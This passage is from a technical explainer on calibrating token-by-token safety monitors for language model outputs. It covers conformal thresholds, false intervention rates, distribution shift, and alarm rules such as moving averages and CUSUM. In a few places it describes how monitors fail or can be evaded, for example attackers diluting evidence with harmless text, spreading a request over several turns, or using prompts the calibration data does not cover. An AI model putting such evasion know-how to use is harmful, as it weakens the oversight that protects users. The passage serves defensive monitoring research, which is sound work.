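A correct probability stays correct even though the monitor chooses when to raise the alarm by watching the score, which often distorts other statistics. This is because each prefix that sets off a first alarm has its own value below *c*, and the share of flagged answers that end safely is a weighted average of those values. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves the corresponding result for hypothesis testing, where correctly calculated odds remain correct when the data determine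 when to stop.

The formula from Ville's inequality applies to one prompt at a time, and *p* varies between prompts. Einbinder and colleagues therefore average (1 − *p*)/*p* over prompts, weighting each prompt by its share of the safe answers. They leave the limit in that form, but it simplifies. A prompt that makes up a share *d* of all prompts supplies a share *dp*/*P* of the safe answers. Multiplying that share by (1 − *p*)/*p* gives *d*(1 − *p*)/*P*. Summed over all prompts, this is (1 − *P*)/*P*, the same expression that counting gives.

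For example, suppose half the prompts get safe answers 99 percent of the time and the other half 73 percent of the time, so that *P* is 0.86. The odds of an unsafe answer are 0.010 for the first half and 0.370 for the second. The first half supplies 57.6 percent of the safe answers and the second half 42.4 percent. Weighting the odds by these shares gives an average of 0.163, which equals 0.14/0.86. The simplification is useful because *P* can be estimated from one labeled sample of ordinary answers, while estimating *p* separately for every prompt would take many answers to each.

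### What the limit amounts to

The table gives the limit for three values of *P*. The first two match prompt collections that Einbinder and colleagues used, and the third represents a safer model or more ordinary prompts.

| Threshold *c* | Most safe answers disturbed per unsafe answer | *P* = 0.76 | *P* = 0.86 | *P* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 8% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 32% | 16% | 1% |
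| 0.8 | 4 | No limit | 65% | 4% |

The limit rises steeply at high thresholds. It quadruples when the threshold goes from 0.2 to 0.5, and quadruples again from 0.5 to 0.8. Once *c* reaches *P*, the formula gives 100 percent or more, so it rules nothing out.

With a perfect score, the threshold *c* limits the share of alarms that are false, which is different from the false intervention rate. Sadhuka and colleagues give an extreme example, in which an alarm is false if the answer would have been correct. The score is 0.005 for 99 percent of answers and 0.5 for the rest, and both values are accurate probabilities of a correct answer. Raising the alarm at scores of 0.01 or less flags about half of the correct answers, although an operator might expect it to flag at most 1 percent of them. This happens because correct answers are so rare that about half of them are among the many with the low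 score. Safety monitors usually face the opposite situation. When nearly all answers are safe, even a fairly high threshold disturbs only a small share of them.

The true rate can also be well below the limit. The counting argument assumes the worst case, in which every flagged answer has a value just under *c* at the first alarm. If *v* is the average value at that moment, the false intervention rate is exactly

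*v*/(1 − *v*) × (1 − *P*)/*P*.

At "vinegar" the value falls from 0.93 to 0.41 in one step, well below a threshold of 0.5. If such drops brought *v* down to 0.2, that threshold would disturb 4 percent of safe answers when *P* is 0.86, instead of the permitted 16 percent.

De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, split the full difference between Ville's limit and the actual probability into three parts. In the gambling picture, these come from jumps past *k*, rounds tilted against the gambler, and money still held by gamblers who have not reached *k*. For a monitor, the third part equals the share of unsafe answers that have not yet set off the alarm, as long as no prefix has yet made an unsafe ending certain. With a perfect score, that share shrinks to zero by the last token.

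### With a perfect score, the threshold only buys time

A perfect score ends at 0 for every unsafe answer, so any threshold above 0 catches all of them. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.001 would therefore cause no misses. For a model whose answers are 86 percent safe, it would also reduce the upper limit on false interventions from 16 percent of safe answers to about one in 6,000.

An operator might still choose a higher threshold so that the alarm comes earlier. At 0.001, the alarm triggers only when the chance of an unsafe ending reaches 99.9 percent. In the bleach example, it would not trigger even at "scrub", where the value is 0.05, and the user could read most of the dangerous recommendation first. But when the alarm comes earlier, more of the possible endings are still safe, so it disrupts more answers that would have turned out well.

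How much earlier a higher threshold triggers the alarm depends on how the answer goes wrong. Under the judge's rules, a slur drops the value straight to 0, so even a tiny threshold catches it at that token. When instructions become dangerous gradually, the threshold determines how many steps the user gets to read.

Real monitors miss unsafe answers because of errors in the estimated value. An unsafe answer is missed when its estimate never falls below the threshold, even though its true value ends at 0. Raising the threshold can catch some of these answers, but it can also cause more false interventions.

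### Why an estimate can break the limit

The counting argument relies on every unsafe answer ending with a true value of 0, and on fewer than a fraction *c* of answers ending safely after the true value first dips. Both conditions can fail for an estimate, but only the second failure can break the limit on *a*. If some unsafe answers escape the alarm, fewer than 1 − *P* of all answers are unsafe and flagged, which lowers the limit. If the estimate is too low when the alarm triggers, the monitor flags more safe answers than the formula allows.

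The training loss used by Einbinder and colleagues pushes estimates in that direction. Even for an ideal network, it makes a threshold of 0.5 act like one of 0.7 on the true value. With *P* at 0.86, that raises the limit from 16 to 38 percent. An operator who knew the exact distortion could convert the threshold to correct for it. Random errors are harder to correct because the running minimum picks out the moments when the estimate is unusually low.

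A score can be accurate on average at every step and still flag too many safe answers. Suppose that at each of ten steps, 100 out of 1,000 answers score 0.4, and 40 of those 100 are safe, so the score is correct as a probability. Suppose also that the 60 unsafe answers are the same at every step, but the 40 safe ones are different each time. After ten steps, a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 has flagged 400 safe answers. If 860 of the 1,000 are safe, that is 47 percent of them, almost three times the limit of 16 percent.

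The true value could not behave like this, because it takes the whole prefix into account. In this example, any answer that scores 0.4 a second time is certain to be unsafe, so its true value would already be 0. A score that is correct on average but doesn't use everything the prefix reveals can repeat the same warning as if it were new. Hendriksen and colleagues similarly note that their result holds when the assumed probabilities are right, and they caution that it has limited practical meaning when researchers choose those probabilities for convenience.

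Slow drift is another danger, and it makes the answer's length matter again. If the estimates tend to decline during safe answers, the estimated odds rise on average, and the game favors the gambler. De la Peña and colleagues derive a limit for such games by adding the expected gains to the starting amount. With a threshold of 0.5 and average starting odds of 0.163, the limit on the false alarm rate is 16 percent without drift. If the odds rise by an average of 0.001 per token, 300 tokens add 0.3 and raise the limit to 46 percent.

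Sadhuka and colleagues observed excess false alarms in experiments with AI agents and a step-by-step reasoning model. After each step, a second model, the verifier, estimated how likely the final answer was to be correct. An alarm counted as false if the answer turned out correct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several pieces of information, raising the alarm whenever the verifier's score fell below 0.4 flagged 60 percent of the correct answers, compared with a target of 40 percent. Adjusting the scores to match observed success rates did not reliably keep false alarms within the target either.

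Missing that target does not by itself prove that the scores were bad, because Sadhuka and colleagues used the target rate as the threshold, and even perfect scores can miss a target set that way. At a threshold of 0.4, the formula permits a false alarm rate of 60 percent if fewer than about 53 percent of the agent's answers are correct. In a more direct test in the same study, they estimated the odds from the verifier's scores and set the alarm with a version of Ville's inequality, which would have guaranteed the target if the odds had been exact. The false alarm rate on HotpotQA was 41 percent against a target of 40, and the method also exceeded its targets on three of the other five collections. They attribute this to errors in the estimated odds.

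Einbinder and colleagues also acknowledge that an estimated value may not behave like a fair game, so they set the threshold from the lowest scores of held-out safe answers instead of using the formula.

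## Choosing the threshold when the value is only estimated

Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022 as a general way to keep an average error rate below a chosen limit. For a monitor, the limit is the target rate α, the highest false intervention rate the operator will accept. Raising the threshold never reduces the number of unsafe answers caught, so the operator wants the highest threshold that meets the target, which conformal risk control finds by counting false interventions.

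### Counting the lowest scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take prompts that played no part in training the predictor, let the base model answer each one undisturbed, and have the judge label the answers.
2. Keep only the safe answers, which form the calibration set.
3. Score every token and record the lowest score in each answer.
4. Pick the highest threshold that would have flagged few enough of these answers.

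With *n* safe answers, "few enough" means at most

⌊(*n* + 1)α⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Einbinder and colleagues held out 1,000 answers for each prompt collection, and about 860 of the HH-RLHF answers were safe. For a target of 5 percent, 861 × 0.05 is 43.05, which rounds down to 43, and subtracting 1 leaves 42. The operator therefore sorts the 860 lowest scores and sets the threshold equal to the 43rd from the bottom, so that exactly 42 answers fall below it if there are no ties. One pass over the answers is enough, because the recorded scores show what any threshold would have done.

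The threshold can flag at most 42 of the 860 safe answers, even though 43 would be exactly 5 percent. Suppose a new safe answer comes from the same source as the other 860. Its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 861 places in the combined ranking. The monitor flags the answer if it lands in the bottom 43 places, which happens with probability 43/861, or 4.99 percent. If the threshold were one place higher, so that it flagged 43 of the original 860, the probability would be 44/861, or 5.11 percent.

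The argument holds only if the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that shuffling them would not change any probabilities. The calibration prompts must therefore be new to the predictor. A network that has memorized its training labels will score safe training answers too high, and a threshold set on those scores would disturb too many safe answers to new prompts. The calibration set also needs many different prompts. Sampling 24 answers to each of 36 prompts would yield about as many answers, but would test the predictor on only 36 prompts.

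In Einbinder and colleagues' experiments, the measured false intervention rate closely followed the target over its whole range. The test prompts came from the same collections as the calibration prompts, so the result confirms that the method works when its assumption holds, but doesn't show whether it works on other kinds of prompts.

### A bad predictor meets the target too

The ranking argument does not require accurate scores. An operator could replace the predictor with a random number generator and still disturb at most 5 percent of safe answers. The monitor would be useless, since it would also catch only about 5 percent of the unsafe ones.

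Calibration therefore removes several problems with estimated values. The training loss distorts the scores but preserves their order, so the calibrated monitor flags the same answers as it would without the distortion. Noise, slow drift and the extra risk in long answers are also present in the calibration answers, so the recorded lowest scores already include their effects.

A bad predictor makes the monitor miss more unsafe answers. Its noise causes deeper accidental dips in safe answers, which lowers the 43rd-lowest safe score and therefore the threshold. Suppose two predictors score the same 1,000 answers, 140 of them unsafe, and each threshold is set to meet the 5 percent target. With the first predictor, the threshold is 0.40, and 112 of the unsafe answers (80 percent) fall below it. With the second, noisier predictor, the threshold is 0.15, and only 49 (35 percent) fall below it.

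Schirmer and colleagues saw a gap of this kind on real data. On FineHarm, they used scores from a model trained to recognize harm token by token, and the monitors caught nearly all of the unsafe answers. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, they used scores from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier from Meta, and detection stayed below 80 percent. False alarms stayed within the target in both tests. The tests also used different conversations, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap.

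Labeling errors can also lower the threshold. If 20 of the 860 "safe" answers are really unsafe and score near the bottom, they use up 20 of the 42 permitted flags. The monitor then flags only 22 of the 840 answers that are truly safe, and it misses unsafe answers it could have caught while still meeting the target.

### High ROC-AUC, few detections

A predictor can rank answers well overall and still catch very few unsafe ones when the target false alarm rate is low. Suppose 6 percent of safe answers score below every unsafe answer, and the other 94 percent score above all of them. ROC-AUC is then 0.94, about the same as for the predictor in value-filtered decoding, but a threshold low enough to spare 95 percent of safe answers catches no unsafe ones. ROC-AUC averages over all possible false alarm rates, most of which no operator would accept, while a calibrated monitor depends on the few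 safe answers with the lowest scores.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured this gap for monitors that combine a probe of the model's internal state with features of the visible text. Gao fixed the thresholds on separate calibration data before testing. The table gives the share of target cases each monitor caught.

| What the monitor had to recognize | ROC-AUC | Caught at 5% target | Caught at 10% target |
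|---|---|---|---|
| A high-stakes request | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| A request the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent about to follow a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |

In the last test, the planted instructions came from text the agent read while using its tools. A probe that averaged the model's internal state over the whole request reached a ROC-AUC of 0.92 on single runs, but at the 5 percent target it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe run. That is a small number of cases, and Gao had planned for at least 40. The 58 percent in the table is less impressive than it looks, because at that threshold the monitor raised false alarms in 20 percent of cases instead of 10.

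Training a predictor for low false alarm rates may help. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao trained a probe to rank well only where false alarms are below 10 percent. ROC-AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10 percent target rose from 78 to 81 percent, with fewer false alarms. A similar probe for the 5 percent target caught 57 percent, compared with 72 percent for the original probe. Gao had already seen the test results when designing these probes, so the improvement needs confirmation on new data.

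### Guarding against an unlucky calibration set

Conformal risk control guarantees that the risk meets the target on average, over calibration sets as well as new answers. An operator has only one calibration set, and it may contain unusually few safe answers with low scores, which makes the threshold too high. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a paper on reasoning models that can decline to answer, points out that the risk for an individual calibration set can therefore exceed the target without contradicting the guarantee.

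The size of this effect follows from the ranking argument. With 860 safe answers and a 5 percent target, the actual false intervention rate lies between about 3.6 and 6.5 percent for 95 percent of calibration sets. It exceeds 5 percent for nearly half of all calibration sets.

Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter variant, which keeps the true rate within the target for all but a small share δ of calibration sets. It computes an upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate at each threshold and chooses the highest threshold whose limit is within the target. If δ is 5 percent, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes allows 32 of the 860 answers to be below the threshold, instead of 42. The more general bound that Schirmer and colleagues use allows 29.

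This protection requires a lower threshold, so the monitor detects fewer unsafe continuations. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, the monitor with the average guarantee caught more wrong solutions than the stricter one. They suggest the stricter version when a single violation would have serious consequences and there is enough calibration data.

The cost also depends on the mathematical bound. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) derives one that holds for every possible threshold at once. It adds a safety margin of

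√(log(2/δ) / 2*m*)

to the rate observed on *m* calibration answers. For 860 answers and the same δ, the margin is 4.6 percentage points, so a 5 percent target would leave room for only 3 flagged answers. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

Even with an exact calculation, very low targets need large calibration sets. At best, the operator can set the threshold at the lowest score in the whole set, so that it flags none of the calibration answers. For this to meet the average guarantee, *n* must be at least 1/α − 1. For the stricter guarantee, Gao gives the minimum as

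log δ / log(1 − α),

rounded up. The table uses a δ of 5 percent for the stricter guarantee.

| Target rate | Fewest safe answers, average guarantee | Fewest, stricter guarantee | Flags allowed among 860, average | Flags allowed among 860, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 85 | 71 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 42 | 32 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | Too few answers | Too few answers |

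These minimums are enough to set a threshold, but it may be a poor one. With 59 answers and a 5 percent target, a single odd answer with a very low score sets the threshold. With more data, the threshold depends less on any single answer, but even with 860 answers and a 1 percent target, the true rate under the average guarantee could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.7 percent.

Low targets matter when a service writes many safe answers. A service that writes a million a day would disturb 50,000 of them at a rate of 5 percent and 1,000 at 0.1 percent. The lowest target that Einbinder and colleagues used in their main comparison was 5 percent.

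When the calibration set is too small, Gao's procedure sets no threshold and leaves the monitor off. This happened in a test with web agents, which had only 23 independent safe cases when even a 10 percent target needed 29. Because the monitor was off, Gao does not count its lack of false alarms as a success.

### Limiting missed answers instead

An operator who cares more about unsafe answers can calibrate on those instead, as Schirmer and colleagues do, and choose the lowest threshold that misses few enough of them. For 140 unsafe answers and a 5 percent limit on misses, the same correction allows 6 misses, since (6 + 1)/141 is just under 5 percent. The threshold is therefore just above the 7th-highest of the 140 answers' lowest scores. As before, the guarantee has an average version and a stricter one.

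The drawback is that false alarms no longer have any limit. The 7th-highest score may belong to an unsafe answer that the predictor scored as almost certainly safe, and the monitor must then flag every safe answer whose score ever falls that low. In the mathematics tests, the false alarm rate was high when Schirmer and colleagues allowed few misses. It was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90 percent of the problems, than for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which solved 26 percent. Schirmer and colleagues connect this to the larger share of correct solutions. But the rate is computed only among correct solutions, so their share does not directly affect it. Another possible reason is that a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work.

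Unsafe answers are also harder to collect. A 5 percent limit on misses requires at least 19 of them for the average guarantee and 59 for the stricter one. If 14 percent of answers are unsafe, a few hundred ordinary answers will include enough. If only 1 percent are unsafe, the operator needs to label about 1,900 answers for the first guarantee and 5,900 for the second. Adding deliberately written unsafe answers would be quicker, but the guarantee would apply only to unsafe answers of that kind.

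Sometimes no threshold can meet both the limit on missed unsafe answers and the limit on disturbed safe ones. For example, missing at most 5 percent of unsafe answers might require a threshold of at least 0.6, while disturbing at most 5 percent of safe answers requires a threshold of at most 0.4. The operator then has to relax one of the limits or find a better predictor.

A third possibility is to limit the share of unsafe answers among those that users actually receive. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies this kind of limit for tasks such as extracting names from text, where the system can withhold an output it does not trust. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the operator will accept only a share α, the system must withhold at least

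(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its outputs. For a model whose answers are 14 percent unsafe and a limit of 5 percent, this comes to 9.5 percent of all answers, even with a perfect predictor. A target for false interventions is always achievable by comparison, because a monitor that never intervenes meets it.

### Who gets interrupted

A false intervention rate of 5 percent does not mean that every user faces a 5 percent risk. Suppose that 90 percent of safe answers respond to ordinary prompts and 10 percent to sensitive ones, such as questions about drugs or self-harm. If the monitor disturbs 1 percent of the first group and 41 percent of the second, the overall rate is

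0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%.

The monitor meets its target, but 82 percent of all false interventions fall on the sensitive tenth.

Even a perfect score can be this uneven. In the earlier example, one kind of prompt gets safe answers 99 percent of the time and the other 73 percent. A threshold of 0.5 flags at most 1 percent of safe answers to the first kind, but the limit for the second is 37 percent. An answer to a risky prompt starts with a lower value, so a smaller dip is enough to set off the alarm.

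In Gao's agent tests, a monitor that read only the visible text raised false alarms in 2.7 percent of all safe cases but in 14.3 percent of those involving the messaging program Slack. Both percentages come from the same two false alarms, which occurred among the 14 safe Slack cases and are too few to reliably estimate how large such gaps usually are.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for the tool calls of AI agents, with a separate threshold for each kind of field in a call. It limits the rate of missed attacks rather than the rate of false alarms. The researchers set the limit at 2 percent, calibrated on three sets of tools, and tested on a fourth. The separate thresholds stayed within the limit in all 24 combinations of model and tool set, while calibration on the overall average did so in 12.

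Calibrating each group separately leaves less data for each one. If the sensitive group makes up a tenth of 860 safe answers, it has only 86. At a 5 percent target, the average guarantee allows 3 of them to be flagged and the stricter one allows none, and a 1 percent target is impossible. The operator must also choose the groups in advance and be able to tell which one a new prompt belongs to. Protecting the sensitive group from false flags also requires a lower threshold for that group, so the monitor misses more unsafe answers to the prompts most likely to produce them.

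The rate is also an average over single answers, not conversations. If each safe answer has an independent 5 percent chance of a false intervention, a user who receives ten of them has a 40 percent chance of at least one. Gao makes this calculation for agents that attempt a task repeatedly. If the interventions are not independent, the figure could be as low as 5 percent, when the same users are always affected, or as high as 50 percent. An operator who wants to limit disrupted conversations should therefore record the lowest score in each conversation and calibrate the threshold on those scores.

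### When the prompts change

Calibration assumes that future safe answers resemble the ones in the calibration set. This assumption can fail if users change, the developer updates the base model, or the operator calibrated on a public dataset chosen for convenience.

A small change in conditions can push the expected error rate only slightly above the target. According to *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, the excess is at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. If a tenth of future safe answers are of a new kind and the rest stay the same, this distance is at most 10 percentage points, so with a 5 percent target the expected error rate is at most 15 percent. The bound is reassuring only when the operator knows that the change is small, and most operators cannot measure it directly.

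Tests have found that false alarm rates can change substantially on new data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that use a model's internal signals to recognize prompts meant to get around its safety training. They set thresholds for a 5 percent false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector's false alarm rate on the ToxicChat collection was between 11.6 and 27.2 percent, depending on the language model. With 200 calibration prompts, chance would typically move the rate by about 1.5 points, so most of the increase must come from the change in prompts.

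*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar failure for guardrails that compare texts for similarity. The researchers chose thresholds that raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On new legitimate tasks, with different request templates and source formats, the guardrails flagged 7.8 percent of the first model's replies and 35.9 percent of the second's. If the tasks had stayed the same, the true rate would almost certainly have been below 2 percent. The strict threshold had also reduced detections for the first model from 11 of 19 cases to 1, so the operator would have lost most of the protection without getting the low false alarm rate.

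In Gao's agent tests, less changed between calibration and testing. The tasks were different, but they came from the same benchmark, and the agent and its settings stayed the same. Thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10 percent still produced rates of 18.7 and 20.0 percent. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases were alike, a rate as high as 18.7 percent would occur by chance less than 0.2 percent of the time.

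All three studies involve prompts or agents rather than token-by-token scores of a chatbot's answers, so their numbers do not carry over directly to value-filtered decoding. They are still relevant to its calibration method, because any threshold set by counting examples may not suit data unlike those examples. A threshold calibrated on safety test prompts, such as those in HH-RLHF, may be badly wrong for everyday requests, in either direction. For example, if everyday answers score higher than answers to test prompts, the monitor would disturb fewer safe answers than intended, but its threshold would also be lower than necessary.

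Tehabsim and colleagues found that recalibrating on recent traffic restored their detectors' false alarm rate, but at the new thresholds the detectors missed most attacks of some kinds. Some of these failures occurred where ROC-AUC was high.

Recalibration cannot help when the score no longer separates safe from unsafe. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, trained probes to recognize unsafe requests about images and then tested them on other benchmarks. ROC-AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. A new threshold would bring false alarms back to the target rate, but at the lower end of that range the monitor would do no better than chance.

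Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold as results come in. Kotte tested this on structured outputs, with a 10 percent limit on errors in released outputs. When the data changed gradually, the error rate exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 tests with a fixed threshold and in only 1 with an adjusted one. When Kotte moved the system to a different dataset, it exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 tests with both methods. These tests were hard because the models were wrong on 40 to 84 percent of the new inputs.

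A third method received the correct result for every input, even when it withheld its output, and stayed within the limit in all 16 tests. Kotte also proves that a method that gets feedback only on released outputs cannot guarantee the limit under arbitrary changes unless it releases nothing. Safety monitors have a related problem, because an intervention hides how the original answer would have ended. To keep checking the false intervention rate, an operator would have to generate answers to recent prompts without intervention, out of users' sight, and label them.

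Deliberate attacks are the most extreme kind of change, since attackers look for prompts that the calibration set does not cover. A limit on false interventions may still hold under an attack that sharply lowers the detection rate, because it concerns safe answers, most of which go to ordinary users. A limit on missed answers is more vulnerable, because it concerns the answers that attackers try to produce. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* tested an attacker who picks the least detectable of the successful attacks from unfamiliar families. With a single fixed threshold, between 3.6 and 6.5 percent got through, above the limit of 2 percent. With the separate thresholds, none got through, although a different attacker might find weaknesses that this test did not cover.

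### After the first change

The false intervention rate counts replacing one word with a synonym the same as rewriting the whole answer. The target therefore limits how many safe answers the monitor changes, but not how much it changes them.

In an example from Einbinder and colleagues, a single change turns a safe answer into an unsafe one. A user asks how to manipulate people emotionally to isolate them. The original and monitored answers share their first 29 words, which call this harmful and then promise to provide something. The base model continues with "knowledge for personal growth" and a warning about the damage manipulation does, and the judge labels its answer safe. The monitored answer continues with "insights" and then lists manipulation tactics, and the judge labels it unsafe. The false intervention rate counts this the same as any other disturbed answer.

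The calibration data contain no information about what happens after an intervention, because the base model wrote all of the answers without one. Once the system replaces a token, the rest of the answer continues from a prefix that the base model might rarely have produced by itself. The predictor may be less accurate after such a prefix, and it may reject several more tokens.

Conformal risk control requires an error that never decreases as the threshold rises. Whether the monitor changes an answer at all meets this requirement, but the amount of change, such as the number of words that differ from the original answer, may not, so an operator may be unable to calibrate on it instead. With a higher threshold, the monitor might replace one early word, after which the answer continues safely. With a lower threshold, it might let that word through and then have to replace a dozen later.

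## One low score or accumulated evidence: other rules for raising the alarm

With a running minimum, one unusual token can interrupt a whole answer, even if the predictor was confident about all the others. A single dip may be noise, so the monitor should arguably weigh the whole history of scores instead. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in probes used to detect help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The probes relied on a few high-scoring tokens, so technical terms in a harmless biology conversation could set off the alarm.

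If the scores were perfect, earlier ones would add nothing to the latest, because the true value already reflects everything in the prefix. A value of 0.2 means an 80 percent chance of an unsafe ending, whether the previous value was 0.9 or 0.3. Earlier scores help only with some kinds of estimation error. If the errors are independent from token to token, several low scores in a row are much stronger evidence than one. But if the predictor misjudges a whole topic as unsafe, its scores will be low throughout the answer, and accumulating them repeats the mistake.

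### Averaging neighboring tokens

*Constitutional Classifiers++* averages token scores over a sliding window during training, so that one spurious token cannot flag a whole conversation. At run time it uses an exponential moving average, which multiplies the latest score by a fixed weight and the old average by one minus that weight, then adds the two. The system stores only one number between tokens. He and colleagues use windows of 16 tokens and a weight of 0.1 for the moving average. *AERIC* (2026), which describes a monitor for implicitly harmful dialogue, uses a weight of 0.3.

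Suppose an answer's score has been steady at 0.9, then drops to 0.1 and stays there. The table shows when each rule would raise the alarm with a threshold of 0.5.

| Rule | Result after one low token | Low tokens needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 1 |
| Moving average, weight 0.3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| Moving average, weight 0.1 | 0.82 | 7 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.85 | 9 |

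Averaging keeps isolated dips from triggering the alarm, but the user may see several more harmful tokens before it goes off. If an answer turns unsafe in its last few words, the average may not fall far enough before the answer ends. The delay is somewhat shorter in practice than in the table, because an operator who calibrates each rule to the same false intervention rate can usually set a higher threshold for the smoother score.

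*AERIC* reports that its monitor ranked conversations about equally well across a range of weights. This does not imply that the alarms come equally early across those weights, or that the monitor catches as much at a low false alarm rate.

He and colleagues mainly changed how the probe is trained. A probe often gets a single label for a whole conversation, and the earlier method gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows, so the probe can fit the label by scoring just one window very high. Their version averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so several must score high, though the windows can overlap and one extreme token could raise all eight. A second change penalizes uneven scores in harmless conversations. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations too generally made the results worse, and the researchers note that evidence of harm can be spread over separate passages.

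At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, they report a 35.55 percent improvement in detection over strong streaming probes. The effects were smaller when the two changes were added one at a time on chemistry conversations. With Llama 3.1 as the monitored model, the eight-window average raised a version of ROC-AUC that emphasizes low false alarm rates from 78.9 to 81.0 percent, and adding the penalty raised it to 81.7 percent. The standard deviations across runs were 1 to 3 points, so chance could explain part of the gain, although the versions ranked in the same order on two other models. On general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens compared with 3,000 for the chemistry ones, the two changes together added only 0.3 to 1.1 points.

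The probe still had trouble with harmless professional conversations full of technical terms, where scores stay high instead of spiking once in a while. He et al. also warn that an attacker could dilute the evidence by adding harmless text, which would not affect a monitor that acts on the single worst score.

### Counting harmful tokens

The Streaming Content Monitor, which Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, counts harmful tokens instead of averaging scores. It classifies each token as harmful or harmless and stops the answer at the *k*-th harmful one, whether or not the harmful tokens are consecutive. With *k* = 1, this is the same as a threshold on the running minimum. With a larger *k*, the alarm depends on the *k*-th lowest score in the answer, so an operator can calibrate the threshold by recording that score for each safe answer.

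Counting harmful-looking tokens reduces false alarms from independent errors. In the earlier example, one safe token in a thousand looks harmful by accident. Waiting for a second such token cuts the share of 300-token answers with a false alarm from 26 to 4 percent, and the share of 1,000-token answers from 63 to 26 percent. The benefit is smaller if errors come in clusters, because the monitor can misscore several tokens in the same phrase.

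Li and colleagues trained and tested the monitor on FineHarm, their collection of about 29,000 word-labeled pairs. They built FineHarm by combining an existing dataset of answers from nine models with new answers, which three moderation services labeled by majority vote. They kept a harmful answer only if a language model judged at least one of its sentences harmful, and a benign answer only if the model judged every sentence benign.

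This filter probably made the test easier. The number of benign answers fell from 29,564 to 16,245, while the number of harmful answers fell only from 14,064 to 12,837. The missing benign answers would be those with at least one sentence that the labeling model labeled harmful, and these are the safe answers most likely to set off a false alarm.

The main results use macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and benign answers. For harmful answers, F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful answers that are flagged). The table compares the monitor with two classifiers built on the same Qwen2.5 models. One judges only complete answers, while the other was trained on complete answers but judges each unfinished one.

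| Size of monitor | Complete answers | Trained on complete answers, used on unfinished ones | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 95.7% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 98.2% | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| 7 billion weights | 92.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |

The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18 percent of their tokens on average. It stopped about half of the answers within the first 10 percent of their tokens and more than 80 percent within the first 30 percent. Training on individual tokens helped, since the ordinary classifiers did much worse on unfinished text.

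For each monitor, Li and colleagues chose the *k* between 1 and 10 that gave the best F1 on separate validation data. As *k* increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Given FineHarm's mix of answers, these figures imply that the false alarm rate fell from roughly 15 percent to 1.5 percent. But a stricter cut-off for calling a token harmful would also reduce false alarms and miss more harmful answers. Because the experiment kept the cut-off fixed, it does not show whether counting works better than acting on the first token that passes a stricter cut-off.

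### Adding up the evidence

Engineers have long used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect when a process goes wrong. At each step, the monitor converts its risk estimate to log-odds, subtracts a reference value and adds the result to a running total. The total cannot go below zero, so a long safe opening cannot offset later signs of danger.

For example, suppose the reference value is −2 and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 5. A token with a risk of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85 and adds 1.15, so five such tokens set off the alarm. A single token with a risk of 0.9 adds only 4.2, which isn't enough to set it off, and five ordinary tokens with a risk of 0.05 then bring the total back to zero.

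*SafeDream* (2026) applies this method to conversations, where an attacker may spread a harmful request over several turns and the risk score for any single turn is weak and noisy. It sets the reference value to the average log-odds in harmless conversations, so harmless turns do not lower the total on average, and random variation can slowly raise it in a long conversation. A higher reference value avoids this but makes the monitor slower to respond to weak signs of an attack.

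Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much accumulating evidence helps at the level of individual tokens. The monitors were meant to detect hallucinations (claims the model made up) rather than harm. Of the 2,700 test answers, 943 contained a hallucination. Itkin set every monitor to average one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens. Delay is the number of tokens between the start of the hallucination and the alarm, averaged over the cases the monitor caught.

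| Monitor | Average delay in tokens |
|---|---|
| Simple linear score for each token | 30.8 |
| More flexible score for each token | 17.9 |
| The flexible score with a cumulative sum | 13.4 |
| Recurrent network with a cumulative sum | 11.5 |

The better score saved 12.9 tokens, and accumulation saved another 4.5. The recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, saved 1.9 more, but this difference could be due to chance.

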